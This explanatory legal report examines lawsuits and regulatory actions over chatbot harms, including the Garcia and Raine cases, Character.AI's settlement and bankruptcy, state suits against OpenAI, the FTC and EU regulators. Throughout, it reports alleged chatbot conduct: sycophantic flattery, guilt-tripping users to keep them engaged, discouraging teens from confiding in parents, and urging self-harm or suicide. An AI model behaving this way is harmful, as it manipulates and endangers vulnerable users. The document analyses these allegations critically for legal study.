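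Most of these lawsuits could depend on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Calvert (2026) argues in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that it does. On that view, most claims, including negligence claims, would probably fail unless the plaintiff could pass the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. The free-speech group FIRE criticises Judge Conway's analysis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* as cursory.

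The critics have a point, since readers have an interest in reading a political argument whether a person or a model wrote it. But free speech wouldn't protect everything a chatbot writes. A false claim to be a licensed therapist is close to ordinary commercial deception, which the First Amendment does not protect. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend, in calls and text messages, to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence. Words that push one vulnerable person towards harm can therefore lead to liability, at least when a human chooses them.

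Conway's order doesn't bind other courts. As FIRE notes, defendants have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The settlement ended the dispute before a higher court could review her reasoning.

### The settlement

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families from Colorado, Texas and New York. Nolan reports that the terms were undisclosed and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The parties in the Texas case said the settlement would probably resolve similar cases too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026).

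JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. In late February the settlement was still pending, and a law firm was claiming a share of it, according to the case history in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Once a settlement is final, the court normally dismisses the case "with prejudice", which bars the family from bringing the same claims again. No one appears to have published what any family received.

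### What the bankruptcy means for people with claims

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the United States on 12 October 2026, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

The lawsuits were probably not the main reason for Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration to the court. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

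On 2 December the company announced two winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would take over the app for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for assets that include a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

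When a company files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it automatically stop. People with claims must submit them to the bankruptcy court by a deadline, and those who miss it usually get nothing. This is a particular problem with manipulation because some victims don't yet know they have a claim.

Most people with injury claims are unsecured creditors, so the company pays them only after it has paid lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. In a hypothetical case where $30 million is left to cover $120 million in unsecured claims, each creditor gets 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $4 million claim gets $1 million. The company reported more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

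Claimants probably can't pursue the buyer instead. According to the court-approved notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A new owner would then run the app without owing anything for past injuries, and the old company would have little left except the sale proceeds.

Insurance may cover some claims, and a filing doesn't usually halt lawsuits against other defendants. Conway's rulings on Google are therefore valuable to families who haven't settled. She held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google. She held that it could also be liable for assisting Character.AI, partly by supplying specialised computing. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports that Google has said it never "had a role in designing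 or managing" Character.AI's models.

Families who received their settlement money well before October can probably keep it. Any family still waiting for money from Character Technologies would have to claim it alongside the other creditors.

The sale also affects evidence. Under its terms, the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but their chat histories could help prove a claim. A family considering a claim would be wise to export the conversations and ask the company to preserve its records before the sale closes, which the company expects around 31 December.

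### The suits against OpenAI and Google

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. They object to design choices such as the model's memory of earlier conversations, its human-like empathy and its tendency to flatter. They also allege that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o to release it ahead of a Google product.

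The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users can't have affected Adam, who died about two weeks before its release. But OpenAI has admitted that none of the tests it required for release measured sycophancy, which may help his parents argue that the company was careless.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Calvert, the company cites his earlier problems and its own safety measures, argues that he misused the product, and says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted. OpenAI can use these referrals to show that its safeguards worked, while the family can argue that the system detected a boy in danger more than 100 times and kept talking to him.

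Two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025, and by June 2026 more than 20 were pending, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. They aren't only about teenagers:

- A California man with bipolar disorder, who survived, alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).
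- A mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*).
- First County Bank represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoia. She was not the user, so the case raises the question of what a chatbot company owes to other people.

Google faces a similar suit over its own chatbot, Gemini. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple allege Gemini led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide. She used Gemini on a school-issued laptop, which weakens any argument that her parents chose the product.

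No trial date in *Raine* appears to have been announced, and no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI or Google is liable in any of these cases. Chatbot companies may already have lost one defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. Stan reports that courts have refused to apply it to chatbots. This makes sense because the company's own model generates the replies.

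### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose an American adult develops clinical depression after a companion app uses guilt for months to keep her talking, and she sues the company for product liability and negligence. The details vary by state, but she has to prove four things.

1. **A product or a duty.** For product liability, she must show that the app is a product. For negligence, she must show that the company owed her a duty of care.
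2. **A defect or a breach.** In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. A safer alternative is strong evidence, and she could point to Flourish, the companion app that used no guilt trips in the audit of farewells. For negligence, she must show that a reasonable company would have acted differently, for example by testing how its app replies to "goodbye".
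3. **Causation.** The defect or carelessness must have been a substantial factor in causing her illness.
4. **Damage.** She must have suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Causation is difficult because depression and suicide have many causes. American civil courts require proof that something is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than Japan's, but group statistics may still fall short of it. If an outcome is R times as common among people who used a product as among similar people who didn't, the share of users' cases that the product caused is, on the simplest assumption,

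(R − 1) ÷ R

This share exceeds one half only if R is greater than 2. Some American courts apply this rule of thumb in toxic chemical cases. The manipulative chatbot in the Gemini experiment on investment funds would narrowly fail this test, with an R of about 1.86. No study has established R for companion apps and suicide.

Plaintiffs therefore need evidence about the individual, and chatbots produce an unusual amount of it. People who blame a chemical for an illness rarely know exactly when and how much they were exposed, but a chatbot's logs can contain every message with its date. The logs can show whether a user's mood got worse after particular replies. They can also help the defence if they show that the user was already unwell when she first opened the app.

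### Distress without physical injury

A user with clinical depression has a better case than one who has lost only sleep and friends. Under Florida's "impact rule", people generally can't recover damages for distress caused by negligence unless the distress results from a physical impact. Other states are less strict, but many still limit such claims to serious distress or particular relationships.

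Claims for *intentional* infliction of emotional distress don't fill this gap. The only claim Conway dismissed was of this kind. In Florida, the defendant's conduct must be outrageous, which she said typically requires offensive physical contact, and Sewell interacted with the characters only through his devices. She added that the conduct was directed at him and that his mother wasn't present. Garcia could still seek damages for his death. But if manipulative messages never count as outrageous because they arrive on a screen, almost no user of a companion app could bring this claim in Florida.

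These limits exist because distress is common, easy to exaggerate and hard to value in money, and courts don't want to hear a case about every cruel remark. But a chatbot can't touch anyone, so a rule that requires physical contact excludes the harm it is most likely to do. Requiring a diagnosed illness would be a better filter because it would keep out trivial claims without depending on how the harm arose.

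Financial losses are easier to recover, at least when they follow from a false statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$650 in damages after its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The claim was against a business that used a chatbot, not the chatbot's developer, and it involved a mistake rather than manipulation. The gym's customer couldn't rely on the decision because everything the gym's chatbot told her was true.

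Unjust enrichment is another possibility, because it depends on what the company gained and doesn't require an injury. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies had taken her son's subscription fees and personal data, and had used the data to hold his attention and collect more. Conway let this claim proceed because she wasn't prepared to say at that stage that access to the app was adequate compensation for the data. A manipulated adult might use the same argument to recover her subscription fees, but at $9.99 a month they would be less than the cost of a lawyer.

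### What the social media trials suggest

A Los Angeles jury's verdict in March 2026 showed that people can win compensation for psychological harm from a digital product. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had worsened her depression, anxiety and distorted view of her body. Like Garcia, she challenged the design of the products, including autoplay and endless scrolling, rather than their content.

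The jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and had failed to warn users. It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70% of each, or $4.2 million in total, and Google for the remaining $1.8 million. Both companies disputed the verdict, which a higher court could still overturn.

This figure often appears beside a larger one, which Stan describes as "$375M in social media verdicts". A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay that amount in the same month, but the state brought the case, and the money is civil penalties, not compensation for families.

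In some respects, chatbot cases should be easier to win than K.G.M.'s. Social media companies can blame other users for harmful posts, but a chatbot's messages come from the company's own model, so the company has no one else to blame, except perhaps a user who wrote the character. The free speech problem is worse, however, because a jury can condemn autoplay without considering the content of any video, but it has to consider a chatbot's words to decide whether they were a guilt trip.

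### What families gain from settling, and what others lose

A settlement gives a family money without years of appeals and spares them cross-examination about their child's life. The timing may also have mattered in Garcia's case, because if the families had held out for a trial, their claims against Character Technologies would have become part of its bankruptcy nine months later.

The lawsuits also seem to have changed the product. In October 2025, while they were pending, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended conversations. According to Nolan, the families' lawyers worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off children who had become dependent on the characters. The Texas complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), sought an injunction as well as damages. An injunction would have been harder to reverse than a company policy, which a new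 owner can change.

But each settlement leaves the same questions about products, causation and speech unresolved for the next family. It may also keep internal documents out of public view. In K.G.M.'s case, for example, TikTok and Snap settled before trial, while Meta and Google had to defend their designs in open court.

Companies have a financial reason to settle the cases that would set the most useful precedents. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of losing a $10 million case, an expected loss of $3 million. If losing would also add $1 million to the cost of each of 50 similar claims, the expected loss rises by $15 million (0.3 × 50 × $1 million). The company might therefore offer the family far more than $3 million, and the family would be sensible to accept. Winning would make the other claims cheaper, so the company has more reason to fight when it expects to win. The cases that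 reach judgment may then be the families' weakest, which would make the law look more favourable to companies than if every family went to trial.

It would be unfair to expect bereaved parents to refuse a settlement for the sake of strangers. Courts and legislatures could instead limit secrecy, for example by requiring companies to disclose safety test results even when a case settles. Companies might then offer smaller settlements, since they pay partly for confidentiality. But other users would learn about the risk, and later plaintiffs would have some evidence from the start.

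| Question | Lawsuit against a chatbot company | Claim in Character Technologies' bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain? | Injured users, parents of injured children, and the estates and close relatives of people who died | People with claims against the company |
| To whom? | State or federal courts | The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware |
| What must they prove? | A defective product or negligence, causation, and damage that the law compensates | The same things if anyone disputes the claim, which they must also file on time |
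| What can the body order? | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages, and sometimes a change to the product | A share of the money left after higher-ranking debts; probably nothing from the buyer |
| What have complainants obtained? | Undisclosed settlements from Character Technologies and Google; no known judgment that a chatbot maker is liable for an injury | No known payment so far |

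## Actions by attorneys general and regulators

A public authority can often win by proving that a practice is likely to harm or mislead consumers in general, whereas a family that sues a chatbot company has to prove what the product did to one person. The authority can also use consumer, data protection and platform laws that don't mention manipulation by AI. At least ten American states have sued OpenAI since June 2026, and European authorities have acted against an AI companion and against addictive design on social media. Some actions by public authorities have changed products, but the only one known to have returned a large sum to users concerned Amazon subscriptions.

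### What a state has to prove

Every American state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which its attorney general can enforce in court. Florida's law is fairly typical, and the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites the court decisions that define the law's terms. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to her detriment. Under one test, a practice is *unfair* if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that its benefits don't outweigh.

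Suppose a state sues the maker of the companion app that learned to use guilt on susceptible users. Deception would be hard to show because adult users know they are talking to software, so an unfairness claim fits better. The state could use the company's own records to show how much sleep users as a group lose because of the tactic. The company would answer that anyone can avoid the injury by closing the app, which is a fair point only if users notice the tactic.

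Averages are more useful to a state than to a family suing over harm to one person. The Gemini experiment on investment funds couldn't prove any one participant's case, but its averages show that about 30 more people in every 100 switched with Gemini than after reading one-sided cards. A state can also usually demand documents before it sues, so it can see test records that an injured user can't.

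A state also does not have to prove that anyone planned the manipulation. Florida's courts can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company that rewards its model for long conversations and never checks how the model prolongs them could meet that test.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose the app sends one guilt-inducing message a night to each of 20 Floridians for a year. If each user counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $200,000. If each message counts, it is $73 million (20 × 365 × $10,000). Refunding those users' subscriptions at $10 a month would cost $2,400. The penalty could deter the company, but the money would go to the state rather than to the users.

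### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Four of the lawsuit's ten counts rely on the consumer law, and the others on negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance.

Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking by any means, because long conversations produce training data and sell subscriptions. The alleged methods include agreeing with users, avoiding the word "no", mimicking emotion and suggesting further topics. In one example, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had made a great mathematical discovery. When it told him he needed the paid plan to develop his theory, he upgraded immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

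These figures come from one extreme case, and Brooks is Canadian, so Florida will still have to show how the design affected Floridians. The complaint also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence of flattery, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions.

Florida says OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to manipulate users, while OpenAI says it was a mistake. Florida could lose this argument and still win a penalty, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, which helps show that it should have known.

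Manipulation is a small part of the case, however. The complaint has 11 paragraphs on flattery and engagement and 31 on Altman's career and character. It also covers mass shootings, false medical information and the collection of children's data.

Florida wants the court to prohibit the practices and award penalties, restitution and damages. It also wants OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and obtaining verifiable consent. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office says it seeks the damages on behalf of the people of Florida. Before any user could receive a share, someone would have to determine what each user had lost.

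### Eight more states, then California

In December 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand stronger safeguards for chatbots (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025).

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts (Nagle, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said her state's law lets her act "on behalf of the whole group of Iowans who have been hurt", and Nebraska's attorney general wanted a Nebraska jury to judge the harm to Nebraskans (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026).

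*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of engineering ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abusing that trust. Arizona comes closest to alleging manipulation. It claims that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona is relying on general consumer law, but Washington's companion chatbot law will specifically cover similar conduct.

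OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children, including parental controls and break reminders. It says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures don't refute the allegation, because a few teenagers could depend heavily on ChatGPT without raising the average much. Phang and colleagues found that emotional use was concentrated among a small minority of users.

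The states want different things from the courts. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) gives these examples:

- Iowa seeks up to $40,000 per violation, reimbursement for harmed consumers and the deletion of all data that OpenAI has obtained from Iowans before a ruling.
- Nebraska seeks $50,000 per violation under a state law on the design of digital services for minors.
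- Idaho seeks $5,000 per violation and a ban on testing advanced models outside secure environments.

Iowa also wants to suspend new tests of advanced models until third parties have verified the safeguards. Such an order would address the danger of AI systems escaping control, but it would not help people whom a chatbot has flattered into bad decisions.

California followed in November with a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health, and a court can order whoever caused it to fix it. States have used this theory against opioid companies with mixed results. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in 2021, partly because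 the court found that nuisance law wasn't meant to regulate the sale of lawful products.

Several of these suits focus on what OpenAI said about safety. These allegations are easier to prove than manipulation because the advertisements are public. But a company that loses on them could comply by changing its advertisements without changing the chatbot. A ruling that the chatbot's design is unfair would do more for users. No court appears to have decided any of the states' claims against OpenAI.

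### Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and in October its attorney general released previously secret passages of the complaint. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes one character that called a user worried about their weight "a whale" and advised them to "starve yourself for a week or two", and another that suggested new places on the body to a user considering cutting themselves.

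These replies are more cruel than manipulative. The most useful passage for a manipulation claim may be a user's March 2025 email to the company's help centre, which reported that a chatbot had told the user to jump off a bridge. A state that has to show what a company should have known can start with the complaints the company received. The release also gives other claimants evidence that a private settlement might have kept confidential.

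The company's bankruptcy doesn't normally stop a state from suing to enforce its consumer law, but Kentucky would have to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy court.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Amazon's refunds

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar national ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, OpenAI, Snap, xAI, and Meta and its subsidiary Instagram. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop their characters, and how they test for harm before and after release.

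The answers could include the records that injured users need. But the FTC was using its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It doesn't appear to have published any findings. Its previous study of social media companies lasted from December 2020 to September 2024.

The FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had used dark patterns to sign people up for Prime without their clear consent, and had made cancelling so laborious that staff named the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic. Amazon settled in September 2025, days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million people, an average of about $43 each. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

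Many of these customers didn't need to file a claim. Amazon automatically paid up to $51 to those who had joined through one of the disputed pages and hardly used Prime's benefits, since low use suggested that they hadn't wanted the subscription. This is a good model for compensating people manipulated by AI, because a chatbot company could use its logs to identify and pay affected users.

The legal basis is harder to copy. The FTC relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. The Act might help the gym's customer if she joined online, because a chatbot that brings up her failed goals before letting her cancel is arguably not a simple way to stop the charges.

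Without a breach of such a statute or an FTC rule, the FTC has difficulty getting refunds for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC couldn't use its usual route to court to recover consumers' money. The FTC generally has to win an administrative case first, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Under that test, a company whose model learned on its own to make users feel guilty would have a good defence.

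### Italy's decisions on Replika

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It was concerned about minors and emotionally fragile people, because Luka promoted the app as a way to improve users' mood but didn't check their age. Luka stopped offering Replika in Italy, and the Garante later suspended the order on conditions that included age checks.

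In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and had no age checks, though it claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the age check Luka later added was deficient. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the underlying model. There appear to be no reports of a court ruling on an appeal. Italian law lets a company end such a case by complying and paying half the fine.

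The Garante issued its first order out of concern about emotional harm, but it imposed the fine for data protection failures. A company with a valid legal basis, a clear privacy notice and a working age check could probably satisfy the Garante on all these points even if it made adults feel guilty for leaving.

The fine went to the state. Users can sue separately under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the distress doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness, but a claimant must show that the breach itself caused it. The parents of a 12-year-old could argue that an age check would have kept their child off the app, but an adult would struggle to show that a better privacy notice would have kept them from becoming attached to it.

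Intervention can also hurt users. In the same month as the Garante's first order, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many users described the change as losing a partner. The order may not have caused Luka's decision, but regulators who abruptly restrict an AI companion should expect some users to grieve.

### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to assess and reduce risks such as serious harm to users' mental well-being. The European Commission supervises these services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

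The European Commission's quickest success on addictive design concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain with points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August the Commission legally bound TikTok to its promise not to bring them back to the EU.

The European Commission opened its main TikTok case in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that the app's design is addictive. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, and considered the app's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission opened a parallel case on Meta's effects on minors in May 2024. Neither case appears to have led to a final decision on addictive design.

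The difference probably lies in what each company had to give up. TikTok could drop a new rewards programme with little harm to its business, but endless scrolling and recommendations are central to that business. Similarly, a chatbot company would lose less from a ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye than from having to stop training on user approval, which is closer to the core of its business.

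These duties will soon apply to ChatGPT, which joined the list of the largest services in August 2026. The stricter duties begin four months after a service joins, and OpenAI will then have to assess whether ChatGPT's design harms users' mental well-being. Most companion apps have far fewer than the 45 million monthly EU users that trigger these duties, so the duties may not cover the apps that people rely on most for company.

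Users harmed by a breach can claim compensation in national courts. A final decision by the Commission would help them, since those courts can't contradict it, but users would still have to prove their own loss.

### Refunds, redesign or deletion

The table compares actions that have produced a result.

| Action | What users received | What changed | What public authorities received |
|---|---|---|---|
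| FTC and Amazon (2025) | $1.5 billion in refunds | Clearer sign-up, easier cancellation | $1 billion |
| Garante and Replika (2023–2025) | Nothing | Suspension in Italy, then age checks | A €5 million fine |
| Commission and TikTok Lite (2024) | Nothing | No rewards for watching in the EU | Nothing |
| US states and Meta (2026) | No known individual payments | Stronger child-safety measures | An $18 billion settlement |

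Design changes help people whom no court would compensate, including those who never noticed the manipulation. But they help only with future harm, so someone who lost a year of friendships because of an app gains little when the app improves.

If a court grants Iowa's request for data deletion, OpenAI might have to erase conversations that an injured Iowan needs to prove her claim. The court could avoid this by ensuring that users get a copy first. Deleting conversations also wouldn't remove what a model has already learned from them. In settlements with the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022, the FTC went further and required the companies to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. An order to delete a model trained to exploit lonely users would remove the tactic, but it would also take away a companion that other users value.

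### Why the authorities reach so few cases

Public actions can proceed without victims having to notice the manipulation, pay a lawyer or relive a child's death in court, all of which can keep individuals from suing. General consumer laws are also harder than AI laws for the federal task force on state regulation to challenge. The threat of many suits at once can push a very large company to act. Levy reports that Meta's settlement in August 2026 ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state.

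That settlement came almost three years after 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. If the suits against OpenAI take as long, the first results will arrive in 2029, when the models will be long out of date. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, still considers the courts faster than Congress, where most of the more than 150 bills on the problem haven't had a committee vote, according to Opsahl.

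Politics also affects who acts. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, although California's is a Democrat. At the FTC, the outgoing leadership referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department in January 2025. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later, opposed it. No lawsuit appears to have followed, and an injured user can't appeal a decision not to sue.

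Authorities with few lawyers also have good reason to pursue the biggest companies and the worst injuries. The suits against OpenAI mainly concern children's deaths and mass shootings. An adult who has been isolated for months by a small companion app may have a sound complaint about an unfair practice, but she depends on an official considering it important enough to pursue.

| Question | State attorneys general | FTC | Data protection authorities in the EU | European Commission, Digital Services Act |
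|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain? | Anyone, but the attorney general decides whether to sue | Anyone, but the FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints | People whose data a company has used | Users, and organisations they authorise |
| To whom? | The attorney general, who goes to the state's courts | The FTC | The national authority, which must report the outcome | The national coordinator, which can pass the complaint on |
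| What must the authority prove? | A practice likely to mislead consumers, or one that injures them unfairly | Much the same; for refunds, usually also a breach of a specific rule or dishonest conduct | A breach of data protection law | A failure to assess or reduce a serious risk, or another breach of the Act |
| What can it obtain or order? | Penalties, orders to stop and, in many states, restitution | Orders to stop, sometimes penalties, refunds or deletion of models | A halt to processing, deletion and fines; courts award compensation | Binding commitments, changes and fines; courts award compensation |
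| What have complainants obtained? | No known result on manipulation by a chatbot | Refunds from Amazon; nothing known on chatbots | A suspension and a fine for Replika, but no known compensation | The end of TikTok Lite's rewards in the EU; nothing known on chatbots |
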